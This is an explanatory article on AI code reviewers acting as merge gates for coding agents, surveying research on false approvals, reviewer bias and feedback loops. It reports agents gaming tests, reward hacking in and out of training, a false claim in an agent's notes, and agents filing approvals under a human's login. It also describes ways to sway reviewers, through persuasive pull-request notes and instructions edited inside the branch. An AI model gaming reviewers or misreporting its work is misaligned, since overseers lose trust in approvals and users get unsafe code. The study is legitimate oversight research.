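# Coding agents and the AI reviewers that decide whether their code is merged

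## How AI review became a condition for merging code

A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository (a project's code and its history), edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little human help. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, and Copilot from GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. The same three companies offer AI reviewers, which are language models that read a proposed change, comment on it, and approve it or ask for changes. At first, these reviewers mostly gave advice, and a person decided whether to merge the change. During 2026, more teams began to let a model's approval satisfy the rule for merging code.

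AI review became a condition for merging code mainly because there was so much more code to review. Anthropic wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that its code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that review was its bottleneck, with many changes skimmed rather than read closely. Anthropic was launching a review product at the time, but the complaint is common enough that it probably isn't just marketing.

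### One change, from edit to merge

Suppose a web application lets users upload files and read them back. Someone notices that a file name containing "../", which means "go up one folder", gives access to files elsewhere on the server. A developer assigns the problem to a coding agent. The agent makes a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version of the code alone, and edits one function there. The diff, a display of exactly what changed, marks removed lines with a minus and added lines with a plus:

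```diff
 UPLOADS = "/srv/uploads"

 def read_upload(name):
-    path = os.path.join(UPLOADS, name)
+    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(UPLOADS, name))
+    if not path.startswith(UPLOADS):
+        raise PermissionError(name)
     return open(path).read()
```

The new code computes the file's full path and rejects the request unless that path begins with the uploads folder. The agent also adds a test that requests "../../etc/passwd" (a standard attack) and confirms that the function rejects it.

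Next the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to add the branch's changes to the main branch. It holds the diff, a description and a comment thread. Opening it starts continuous integration (CI), an automatic service that builds the project and runs its tests on every new version. Each CI job reports a status, and an administrator can make a job a required check, so nobody can merge until it passes. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a status of "skipped" or "neutral" also satisfies a required check.

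Administrators can also require a set number of approving reviews from people with permission to change the repository, or approval from the designated owner of the affected files. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of a rule that requires two reviews from the security team for any change to authentication files. A merge gate is any check or approval that must succeed before the merge. Once a change has passed every gate, someone merges it into the main branch, or GitHub does so automatically.

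The AI reviewer runs alongside the CI jobs, after a pull request is opened and before it is merged. A developer can request a review manually, or a repository rule can request one for every pull request. GitHub says Copilot usually finishes in under 30 seconds. Copilot often attaches a ready-made correction to its comment, and a "Fix with Copilot" button sends the comment to the coding agent, which can commit a correction to the same pull request. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* describes a similar feature, in which a one-line comment asking for a fix starts a task that can push new code to the branch. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, describes this as ordinary practice on the team that builds Claude Code. An agent works on an issue that a reviewer found and has already updated the pull request once by the time the author returns.

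In the example, the reviewer might ask for a clearer error message, the agent would write one, and a second review might find no other problems.

Teams can store written instructions for Copilot's reviewer in the repository. Copilot reads them from the branch under review, not from the main branch, so a pull request can change the instructions for its own review. GitHub presents this as a convenience, since a team can try out new instructions before merging them.

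### Advice, vetoes and approvals that count

How much AI review affects an agent's code depends on what happens when the reviewer objects. On GitHub, a reviewer can have roughly three levels of authority.

In its weakest form, AI review is only advice. When GitHub released Copilot's reviewer to all paying users in April 2025, it suggested that developers start on the reviewer's comments while waiting for a human review. GitHub's *Copilot code review now generally available* (2025) reports that more than a million developers had tried it in just over a month of public preview. That September, GitHub separated automatic AI review from its merge protections, so that a team could have every pull request reviewed without making the review a condition for merging (GitHub, *Copilot code review*, 2025). By default, Copilot still leaves a "Comment" review, which doesn't count toward the required approvals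 and which the author can ignore. In July 2026, GitHub began adding Copilot as a reviewer automatically wherever a team switched on a related product, but it reversed this within weeks after users objected (GitHub, 2026).

A stronger arrangement lets the reviewer's findings block a merge. A team can do this by requiring that every comment thread be resolved first, which makes each AI comment a small obstacle to merging. But someone can resolve a thread without fixing the code, and the reasons that GitHub now offers for closing a Copilot comment include "Won't fix" and "Incorrect". A stricter method is to run an AI reviewer as a CI job and make that job a required check. OpenAI, for instance, offers a security scanner that teams can run in CI beside their existing checks. The AI reviewer can then block a merge but cannot authorize one by itself, so where the rules also require human approval,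 a person may still catch a flaw that it misses. However, any person or program with write permission, which coding agents often have, can set the status of a check unless the administrator has specified which app must report it.

The strongest form is an approval that counts toward the merge rule, which GitHub introduced as a public preview on 1 September 2026. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment alone doesn't count as an approval, but administrators can authorise Copilot to submit one that satisfies the required-approvals rule, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. The feature is off by default. Administrators control it for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and at the repository level they can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. If anyone pushes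 new commits after the approval, GitHub dismisses it, and the team can request another review.

If a repository requires one approval and lets Copilot approve this part of the code, the file-upload change needs only passing tests and one model's approval, and no person has to read it. A careful administrator would presumably keep code like this off the permitted paths, which is the purpose of the path limit. New commits dismiss earlier approvals, so an agent can't win approval for harmless code and then use it to merge something added later. But each time Copilot withholds approval, the agent can revise the code and someone can ask for another review.

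Anthropic also has a product, in beta since November, whose agents review code, fix pull requests and grant approvals according to a policy, according to *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026). Some large companies, including Anthropic and Meta, add further safeguards to automatic approval. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes Anthropic's layers of review. Meta's RADAR system merges low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and an LLM review, as *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (InfoQ, 2026) reports.

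AI approvals can also count without anyone having switched on a feature. GitHub's 2025 rules for its own coding agent barred the person who assigned a task to Copilot from giving the required approval, but no such bar applies to another company's agent working under a human's login. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises an audit that Adam Manji, technical lead at the fintech startup Bashi AI, did of his own account. Of 263 merges that needed a second person's approval, 71 rested only on an approval that a coding agent had filed under his name. GitHub logged each one as his, and he had kept no record of which approvals he had decided himself and which he had delegated. This is one startup, and nobody knows how typical it is, but it suggests that counting only officially enabled AI approvals will give too low a total.

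### How common the arrangement is

The best recent figures come from a 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe (325 completed it). Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Only 14% said their organisations have clearly defined standards for reviewing AI-generated code and apply them consistently. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, and both findings could help it sell an independent reviewer.

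In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, so the 47% must include many organisations where humans also review the code. That human review is often shallow, though, as 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. None of these figures measures how many teams merge on a model's approval alone.

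Activity on GitHub is consistent with the survey. According to a study of pull requests summarised on Daniel Vaughan's blog (2026), those that the same AI product both wrote and reviewed rose from 40 in the first quarter of 2025 to 57,080 in the third, and those where one AI product reviewed another's work rose from 57 to 25,492. Nearly all of this activity came before AI approvals could count towards merging, so the figures show how fast AI review spread but are little evidence of its authority over merges. OpenAI now automatically reviews every internal pull request because, it says, developers cannot assume that systems which generate code are trustworthy or correct.

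### Approval as a stand-in for safety

The file-upload fix above is unsafe because `startswith` only checks whether the path begins with the characters `/srv/uploads`. If the server also has a folder called `/srv/uploads-private`, a request for "../uploads-private/keys.txt" passes the check and returns the file. The agent's test doesn't catch this because `/etc/passwd` doesn't begin with `/srv/uploads`. Comparing against `/srv/uploads/`, with the trailing slash, would fix it. A hurried reviewer, human or AI, could miss the flaw because the change adds a security check and a passing test, and does stop the attack that the user reported.

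Teams want to merge code that is safe, with no security holes and nothing that will break in use, but nobody can measure that at the moment of merging. They can easily record whether a reviewer approved the code, so approval serves as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for safety. The proxy was imperfect long before AI arrived. In a test OpenAI describes, the monitoring company Datadog reconstructed pull requests that had passed review and later contributed to incidents. Datadog gave them to Codex and asked the engineers who owned the incidents whether its comments would have made a difference. The engineers said yes for about 22% of the incidents, and thought the comments would not have helped with the rest. That is a real gain over the original reviewers, although the engineers were judging with hindsight and OpenAI was promoting a product.

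The standard measure of this weakness is the false approval rate, the share of unsafe or incorrect changes that a reviewer approves. Suppose an agent submits 100 unsafe changes, 80 with no path check and 20 with the faulty check above. A reviewer that rejects the 80 and approves the 20 has a false approval rate of 20%. The agent might then adapt to the rejections by writing correct checks in those 80 cases, which leaves 20 unsafe changes, or by writing the faulty check everywhere, which leaves all 100 unsafe. The same reviewer would approve every unsafe change in either case, so its false approval rate would be 100%. A rate measured before the agent adapts can therefore be a poor guide afterwards. Most teams are badly placed to notice, since only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production.

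An agent can adapt within a single pull request, by revising until the reviewer approves. It can also adapt through training, usually by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the reward is an AI reviewer's approval, the correct path check and the faulty one earn the same score, so the reward does not favour the correct one. If the faulty version is easier to produce, training may well favour it.

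Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the proxy score without achieving what the proxy was meant to measure. It requires no intention to deceive. A single faulty check that gets past review is an ordinary mistake, but it becomes reward hacking when the agent writes such checks more often because they pass. Turning on GitHub's approval feature doesn't by itself retrain a coding agent, so a team using a finished product faces such mistakes directly but faces reward hacking only if verdicts from its reviewer, or a similar one, are used in training.

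Approval still has some value as a target for agents. Much of what an agent does to satisfy a competent reviewer, such as validating input or adding a missing test, also makes the code safer. If the reviewer never made mistakes, winning approval and writing safe code would be the same goal. But real reviewers approve some unsafe code. The question is when pressure for approval stops leading an agent to write safer code and starts leading it to write unsafe code that passes review.

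## What AI reviewers catch, what they miss and what sways them

AI reviewers give false approvals and also raise false alarms, objecting to code that has nothing wrong with it. Only false approvals let an agent get unsafe code merged, but false alarms matter too, because a team that tires of them may tell the reviewer to object less often.

### From diff to verdict

A review starts from the diff, which doesn't show what the author forgot. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python web framework. The task was to make a database lookup reject any value other than true or false. A coding agent added the check `self.rhs not in (True, False)` in the right place, along with a test. But Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so the lookup still accepts 1, and nothing in the diff points to this missing case.

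AI reviewers can use much more than the diff. According to *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026), CodeRabbit's reviewer copies the whole repository, maps how its parts depend on each other and collects the output of more than 25 scanning tools. It also reads past issues and developers' earlier corrections.

The reviewer then investigates, in some cases with read-only access. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) describes Airbnb's security reviewer, which has up to 60 turns to open files, list folders and search file names.

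Other reviewers can run code. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of a change to cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects. The coding agent had written in its working notes that a new conversion path would still apply developers' custom rules. The reviewer set up a rule that always returns 999, ran the new path and got 1, which showed that the agent's claim was false.

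Finally, the reviewer must reach a verdict, and it may accept a patch even after finding the flaw. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong patches. At high effort, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches, even though it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. The researchers did not establish why, but Haiku may have decided that the task didn't require the behaviour the patch got wrong. A person who read those 16 reviews could still have stopped the merges, but a merge gate that checks only the verdict would have let all 28 patches through.

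### How many flaws reviewers find

Early results were poor. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on short functions. The best, GPT-4-turbo, judged half of the wrong functions to be correct. Today's models are far stronger, but researchers now test them on harder material.

The Airbnb study is the closest match to merge review. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri collected confirmed vulnerabilities from the company's bug bounty programme (which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws), from penetration tests and from Airbnb's own engineers. They traced 40 of these to the pull requests that introduced them. They gave each pull request to an AI reviewer with Airbnb's production prompt, without saying whether it contained a flaw. GPT-5.5 then compared the reviewer's findings with the original report and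 judged whether acting on those findings would have largely fixed the flaw.

By this measure, GPT-5.5 found 52.5% of the flaws, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 32.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 found 17.5%. With only 40 cases, the margins of error are wide (roughly 37% to 67% for GPT-5.5), and only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is statistically significant. GPT-5.5 also judged its own findings, which may have inflated its score. But all of these flaws had already got past whatever checks Airbnb had at the time, so they are probably harder to spot than most. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

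A reviewer that misses the known flaw might still withhold approval because of something else. But GPT-5.5 reported nothing on 74% of the pull requests where it missed the flaw, so a merge gate that approved every pull request with no findings would have approved about 14 of the 40.

The review records show some of the reasons. Opus 4.7 returned an empty report on 12 of the 40 pull requests without opening a single file. These were mostly small diffs, such as a one-line parameter change, where access control flaws often enter unnoticed. Sonnet 4.6 tended to stop once it found a plausible safeguard nearby, without checking that the safeguard covered the code in question. In one case, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 both examined code that let callers skip a permission check. Sonnet described it as an unconventional coding approach, while GPT-5.5 worked out that anyone could use it to trigger a privileged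 operation on behalf of any user.

The prompt probably explains part of the problem. It tells the reviewer to consider only what the diff introduces, drop findings below 0.7 confidence, and miss a theoretical issue rather than make noise. The researchers instead asked the models to audit the repository as it stood just before each fix, using a prompt that demanded a wide search. The models made about twice as many tool calls, and of 49 flaws, Sonnet found 71%, GPT-5.5 found 61% and Opus found 37%.

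Reviewers also miss many ordinary bugs. Luo and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review 339 changes that coding agents had written for 113 tasks. They had a model compare each change with a reference solution and list the comments a good review should contain, 882 in total. GPT-5.6 Sol made 23.0% of these comments when it had the diff and the repository. The share rose to 25.9% when it also had the coding agent's full working record, and to 30.4% when it first turned that record into specific questions to check.

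Some of the missing comments may not describe real defects, because a reference solution is not the only valid way to do the task. The 51 comments that explained why a change failed its tests are a better guide, and the specific questions raised recovery of those comments from 22.9% to 40.4%. Some of that gain may come from the user's original request rather than the agent's working notes. The record includes the request, but the reviewers with only the diff and repository did not get it, so they had to guess what the change was for.

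### Evidence that a reviewer can check

If reading more text helps a reviewer only a little, another option is to give it test results. Guo and colleagues studied this with 154 changes that GPT-5.4 had made to open-source Python projects. Hidden official tests showed that 101 were defective, and in 76 of those the agent had left out something the task required. The researchers deliberately chose reviewers that were older or smaller models than the coding agent. On a development set of 32 changes, Llama-3.1-8B saw only the diffs and approved all nine changes that had omissions.

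The researchers then gave the reviewers an organised but unchecked summary of the requirements, the changed code and possible gaps. On the other 122 changes, GPT-4.1 now caught 69% of the defects but rejected 62% of the correct changes. Qwen3-235B rejected 19% of the correct changes but caught only 28% of the defects. None of the six reviewers could reliably tell good changes from bad ones, and the larger models weren't consistently better.

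When the researchers added the results of the official tests, GPT-4.1 and one other model classified all 122 changes correctly. Those tests defined what counted as a correct change, so the reviewers had to do little more than read the results. This shows that a decisive check can make up for a weak reviewer, but a team merging new code usually has no such check.

In the realistic version of the experiment, a model wrote tests from the task description. The researchers kept only the tests that failed on the original code, to make sure each one tested something the change was supposed to fix. The resulting system caught 76% of the defects but also rejected 66% of the correct changes.

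A failed test was good evidence that a change was wrong, since 82% of the rejections based on one were right. But only 30% of the changes that the system accepted because of a passed test were correct. That is about the same as the share of correct changes among all those that altered any code, so a passed test seems to have been almost no evidence that a change was correct. The agent's own test in the file-upload example has the same weakness, because it tries only one attack and passes while another still works.

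### False alarms

Developers dismiss many of the comments from AI reviewers. Lin and colleagues studied 31,073 CodeRabbit comments from 239 GitHub projects and developers' replies to them. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments, accepted 36.4% and discussed the rest with colleagues.

Luo and colleagues point out that this rejection rate is not a false-positive rate. In 42% of the rejections, the comment was valid but the developer had chosen the design on purpose or preferred another style. One developer, for instance, declined to add error handling to a prototype. In 43.3% of the rejections, or about 24% of all the comments in the study, the reviewer had misidentified a problem. One such comment warned of an endless loop that the server already prevented.

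Even the 24% is uncertain. The study covers only comments that received a reply, which were fewer than one in ten of those CodeRabbit left, and nobody knows what developers thought of the rest. GPT-5.1 sorted most of the replies, with instructions to count a reply as a rejection unless it showed agreement, action or a question to a colleague. The data end in September 2025, and the share of accepted comments had been rising by about half a percentage point a month.

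Making a reviewer stricter therefore leads it to reject more correct code, and making it more lenient lets more flaws through. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models with three styles of prompt and found that they frequently made both mistakes. Prompt changes that reduced one error increased the other.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, most false alarms concerned behaviour that the project's official fix shares. The researchers had to count these objections as errors because the patch passed the tests, but a careful maintainer might have wanted to hear about some of them.

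### Recognising code written to pass tests

LLM judges have done well at the narrower task of recognising code that games its tests. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a folder that also held the test cases and the script that ran them. An agent could cheat by copying the expected answers into its program or by editing the tests. An LLM judge then read the problem and the final program, and classified the program as an honest attempt, a shortcut that works only for some inputs, or reward hacking.

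On clearly specified problems, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case of reward hacking. It did better than held-out tests, which the agent never sees. Three of Claude Code's programs passed every visible and held-out test with a shortcut that did not solve the general problem.

The result rests on very few cases, though. Gabor and colleagues count 12 true cases of reward hacking among the 308 programs used to compare judges, and their percentages imply that only about four came from clearly specified problems. They also didn't manually check most of the programs that no detector had flagged, so every detector may have missed some cases. On the nine or so problems with ambiguous specifications or faulty tests, GPT-5 missed two cases and raised two false alarms.

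A contest program fits in one file and has an exact specification, and an answer copied from a test file looks out of place in it. A pull request in a large codebase lacks these advantages, so Gabor and colleagues expect detection to be harder there. They cite other work in which LLM judges did substantially worse on real repositories than on contest problems. Their own result is a good reason to use a judge to look for blatant cheating, but it is only weak evidence that a judge would catch subtle flaws like the faulty path check, which an honest programmer could also have written.

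### What sways a verdict without changing the code

A coding agent writes a pull request's description, commit messages and comments as well as its code, so it can affect how the reviewer sees the change without altering what the code does.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) measured how much such cues matter. They asked LLM judges to pick the better answer in 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks, each with one correct and one wrong. They then attached a short note to the first answer and left the code unchanged, so the note would make no difference to a judge that looked only at the code. One note described the first answer's tone as confident and constructive and the other's as hesitant. Another called the first answer a refined revision of the second.

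The table gives the results for code repair, the task closest to reviewing a patch. The top row shows each judge's accuracy without a note, and the other rows show how many percentage points the note raised or lowered it.

| Note on the first answer | Qwen3-4B, first answer correct | Qwen3-4B, first answer wrong | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, first answer correct | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, first answer wrong | GPT, first answer correct |
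|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 74% | 80% | 67% | 49% | 83% |
| Confident tone | +9 | −6 | +26 | −37 | +9 |
| "Refined" version | +10 | −12 | +20 | −29 | +10 |
| Follows an expert handbook | +5 | −6 | +15 | −23 | +5 |
| Shows step-by-step reasoning | +8 | −8 | +12 | −17 | +8 |
| 90% of developers prefer this style | −5 | +4 | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| Long and highly detailed | −5 | +2 | −16 | +12 | −5 |

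The first four notes made the two Qwen judges more likely to choose the answer they were attached to, whether or not it was correct. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the correct answer only 13% of the time when the wrong one had the confident-tone note. The researchers expected the note about length, which stands in for a long self-justifying comment, to have the same effect, but it mostly made the judges less likely to choose the answer. The claim of majority support also made Qwen3-4B less likely to choose an answer. A note saying that the judge's own model family had written the answer changed these repair results by three points at most.

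The order of the answers mattered even without a note. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B favoured whichever answer came first, and Qwen3-4B did slightly better when the correct answer came second. This bias could matter when a judge chooses between several candidate patches, but it can't affect the review of a single pull request.

The GPT column is weak evidence, mainly because it probably contains an error. Its changes from baseline match Qwen3-4B's to a hundredth of a percentage point for all 11 notes on all three tasks in the study, and two different models would almost never produce identical results. Zhao and colleagues also tested the GPT judge only with the correct answer first, and they do not say which version of GPT it was.

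That leaves two small open models, one of which, Qwen3-4B, gave a usable verdict on only 44% of the pairs. Products like Copilot and Codex run much larger models, and a reviewer that can open files and run code has better evidence than a note about tone. The study shows that wording alone can change a judge's verdict on identical code, but the size of the effect on a commercial reviewer is unknown.

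### Why average accuracy is not enough

As the earlier example of 100 unsafe changes showed, a reviewer's false approval rate can rise once an agent adapts to it. The accuracy figures above have the same weakness, because each is an average over a particular set of code. If unsafe changes come in several types, the false approval rate is

R = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + …

where p₁ is the share of unsafe changes that are of type 1, a₁ is how often the reviewer approves that type, and so on. The researchers who build a benchmark fix the shares when they choose the test cases. If a reviewer approves 5% of missing permission checks and 90% of unsafe file loading, and the benchmark contains nine of the first for every one of the second, its false approval rate is 13.5%. If an agent's unsafe changes have the opposite mix, the same reviewer's rate is 81.5%.

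Pressure for approval pushes the mix in that direction, although the harm also depends on how often the agent writes each flaw at all.

How far an agent can exploit this depends on whether the reviewer's errors are random or systematic. A random error varies from one review to the next. If a reviewer has a 30% chance of approving a certain flawed change in each independent review, a majority vote of three reviews approves it 22% of the time, and a vote of nine about 10%. Voting helps only if the team counts all the votes. If the team accepts the first approval, the flawed change has a 66% chance of passing within three tries.

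A reviewer with a systematic error might always approve the same 30% of flawed changes and always reject the rest, in which case more votes don't change the result. An agent can also learn from a systematic error much more easily than from a random one, because the reviewer approves the same flawed pattern every time rather than only sometimes.

Many of the errors in these studies look systematic. Guo and colleagues already took the majority of five votes for each verdict in their main comparisons, and found that only better evidence, not more votes or a different reviewer, improved results consistently. In the Airbnb audits, GPT-5.5 opened three files that loaded YAML, a common configuration format, in a way that can let an attacker run code on the server, but it reported nothing in any of the three cases.

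An AI reviewer can become more consistent because something is swaying it. In Zhao and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same verdict twice on only 66% of the code-repair pairs without a note, but on 87% with the confident-tone note. The model was mostly following the note, but a team that checked it by repeating reviews would have thought it had become more reliable.

Using several different models can remove some systematic errors. Sonnet 4.6 reliably flagged the unsafe YAML loading that GPT-5.5 passed over. But Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri also found four kinds of flaw that all three of their models consistently missed:

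- errors in business logic, and bugs that let someone exhaust a system's resources
- known vulnerabilities in outside libraries
- responses that expose fields the company considers internal
- attacks in which a user's input passes through several services before it does damage

The researchers think better tools and company-specific data could close some of these gaps. Until then, adding another of these models to the panel would help little, and the reviewers would rarely object when an agent wrote code with such flaws.

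## How a reviewer's verdicts change what an agent writes

A reviewer's verdict can change what an agent writes in four ways. The agent can revise a rejected change and resubmit it. It can also write several versions and submit the one that scores highest. Someone can save a lesson from the review in a file or memory that the agent reads before later tasks. Finally, the company that trains the model can turn verdicts, merges or users' reactions into rewards and use them to update the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

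| Route | What reaches the agent or its training | How soon it takes effect | What lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revising one change | A verdict and comments | Within minutes | The merged code |
| Choosing among candidates | A score or ranking | Before the agent submits anything | The chosen code |
| Saving lessons | A written fact or rule | From the next task | The note, until it expires or someone removes it |
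| Updating weights | Rewards computed from many tasks | Hours to months | A changed model, for everyone who uses it |

In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) survey agents that retain lessons from their own work. They argue that the deeper a change to an agent goes, the more later decisions it can affect and the harder it is to trace or reverse. A team can revert a bad merge or delete a bad rule, but it can't remove a habit from the model's weights by deleting a single line.

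### Revising until the reviewer approves

An agent can revise its code in response to a reviewer without any training, as long as the merge gate lets it try again. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI built an internal product of about a million lines of code in five months without writing any by hand. Engineers tell Codex to review its own change, request reviews from other agents, respond to the comments, and repeat until every agent reviewer approves. People may review the pull requests but don't have to, and Codex often merges its own. The team keeps few blocking gates, a practice Lopopolo says would be irresponsible for a team that produced less code.

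This example shows how resubmitting code until the reviewer approves it can affect what gets merged. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 changes, of which 100 are unsafe, and in each round the reviewer approves 10% of the unsafe changes and 90% of the safe ones. After one round, it has approved 10 unsafe changes and 810 safe ones, so about 1.2% of the approved changes are unsafe, compared with 10% of those submitted.

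The reviewer has also rejected 90 unsafe changes and 90 safe ones. Suppose the agent resubmits them with edits that repair nothing, and the reviewer judges each resubmission independently. An unsafe change has a 0.9 chance of being rejected each round, so the chance that it is approved within five rounds, including the first review, is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Nearly all the safe changes are approved too. The approved code then contains 41 unsafe changes out of 941, or about 4.4%. With unlimited rounds, the reviewer would eventually approve everything, and the unsafe share would return to 10%.

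Real repairs help a great deal. If the agent truly fixes half of the rejected unsafe changes each time, only 45 of the 90 are still unsafe in the second round, and the reviewer approves 4.5 of them on average. The number of unsafe changes still waiting shrinks by a factor of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 each round, so the unsafe approvals over five rounds are

10 + 4.5 + 2.0 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 17.8

The repaired changes now count as safe, and the reviewer approves about 978 safe changes in total. Unsafe changes then make up 17.8 of the 996 approved, or about 1.8%, and further rounds barely change that share.

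More generally, if the reviewer approves a share *a* of unsafe changes in each round and the agent repairs a share *r* of those it rejects, the fraction of the original unsafe changes that get through in *n* rounds is

a(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q), where q = (1 − a)(1 − r)

The agent in this example would have to repair 80% of its rejected unsafe changes each time to keep the unsafe share at the 1.2% of a single round. Further rounds add risk, but stopping after one would leave 90 safe changes unmerged.

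All of this assumes that the rounds are independent and the reviewer's error rates stay the same. If the errors are systematic, resubmitting without a repair would gain nothing, and the unsafe share would stay at about 1.1% however often the agent tried.

But an agent usually edits its code in response to the reviewer's comments before resubmitting it, and an edit can remove whatever the reviewer noticed while leaving the flaw in place. In the file-upload example, a reviewer that rejects code with no path check may well accept the faulty `startswith` check in the next round. Suppose this raises the approval rate for unsafe changes from 10% in the first round to 50% in later ones. If the agent never fixed the flaws, the reviewer would approve 94 of the 100 unsafe changes within five rounds, and 9.5% of the approved code would be unsafe, almost the same share as with no reviewer.

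### What agents do with feedback, good and bad

The calculation also assumes that revision never damages a safe change, but experiments show that it can. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model solved 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. A reviewer then read each solution, without running it, and submitted a final version. The table gives the share of solutions that passed hidden tests.

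| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

An agent that accepts every correction also takes on the reviewer's mistakes. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's solutions, it fixed 26 wrong ones and broke 5 correct ones. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's, it fixed 3 and broke 13, about one in eight of those Claude had got right.

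Review probably doesn't account for all of the gain in the first row. Claude solved 106 problems alone and 104 when it started from GPT-5.5's drafts, so it may have largely been solving the problems again. The reviewers also wrote the final versions themselves, whereas a coding agent that receives a comment can check it, run the tests and decline the advice. Such an agent might lose fewer correct solutions than these figures suggest.

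In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how readily agents decline bad advice, using test results as the advice. For each of 184 contest problems, they swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests, which made both tests wrong. In each turn, the model saw one test that its program had failed and could then revise the program. They used hidden tests, all of them correct, to measure whether the program worked.

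All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse after revising than at the start. For most of them, the largest drop came in the first revision. Sonnet 4.5 got worse over successive turns, although it improved steadily when all the tests were correct. GPT-5 tended to follow a wrong test in one turn and undo the damage when it next received a correct one.

The models often rewrote a working program to solve a different problem, apparently because they had concluded that they misread the task. This made up 40–70% of the errors in most models. Someone reading the diff would have little reason to suspect it, because the new code looks like a sincere attempt. Obvious cheating, such as adding a special case that returned the wrong answer for the wrong test, was relatively rare in most models.

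Chen and colleagues call this behaviour in-context reward hacking, meaning that the model goes wrong in response to feedback within one task, without any change to its weights. Alexander Pan and colleagues had already used the term in a 2024 paper on feedback loops.

Ordinary training made the problem worse. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small models to improve their programs over several turns, with rewards based on correct hidden tests. Errors of this type rose from 229 to 855 in Qwen3 8B and from 61 to 196 in R1-Distill 8B. The training never rewarded a model for satisfying a wrong test, but the feedback it supplied was always accurate, and the models seem to have learned to rely on feedback too heavily. When the researchers added several thousand examples with wrong feedback to the training data, the errors fell to 85 and 119. The Qwen model also became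 slightly worse at a separate set of problems, apparently because it responded less to correct feedback.

It's unclear whether agents would give in to a mistaken review comment as easily as to a wrong test. They might resist the comment more because it looks like an opinion, while a failed test looks like a fact. But an agent can ignore one wrong test and still submit its program, whereas it can't get anything merged if it ignores a reviewer that controls merging.

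Revision can also introduce new flaws while it removes old ones. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) followed code through ten rounds of AI revision and found that vulnerabilities accumulated even when the prompts asked for better security, while each version tended to look more sophisticated than the last. That more polished appearance could raise the approval rate in later rounds. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

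A contributor who wants to keep a flaw in their code can also use a reviewer's comments to get that code approved, as Gong, Zhang and colleagues found in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (2026).

### Submitting the version that scores best

An agent can write many candidate changes and let a scoring model choose one, instead of revising a single change. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes two designs. In one, the model scores each candidate separately, so the scores must be comparable across candidates. In the other, it compares candidates with each other, which avoids that requirement but takes more calls to the model. Developers can also reuse the scoring models to provide rewards in training.

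Selection improves the code when the scoring model ranks correct code highest, but it can make a rare flaw common when the model ranks flawed code higher. Suppose that 2% of an agent's attempts at the upload fix contain the faulty path check, and that the scoring model scores this version above every correct one, perhaps because it is shorter. An agent that writes one version submits the faulty check 2% of the time. An agent that writes 16 versions and submits the one with the highest score submits the faulty check 28% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁶), because a version with the faulty check has the highest score whenever there is one among the 16.

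*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) measured the effect with 1,920 programs, 16 for each problem. LLM judges chose the best program for each problem without a correct solution to compare against, and unit tests showed which programs worked. The gap between approval and correctness, where zero means the two match, was 0.59 when Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs and 0.38 when the larger Qwen3-8B judged them. Qwen3-1.7B had not been trained to please these judges.

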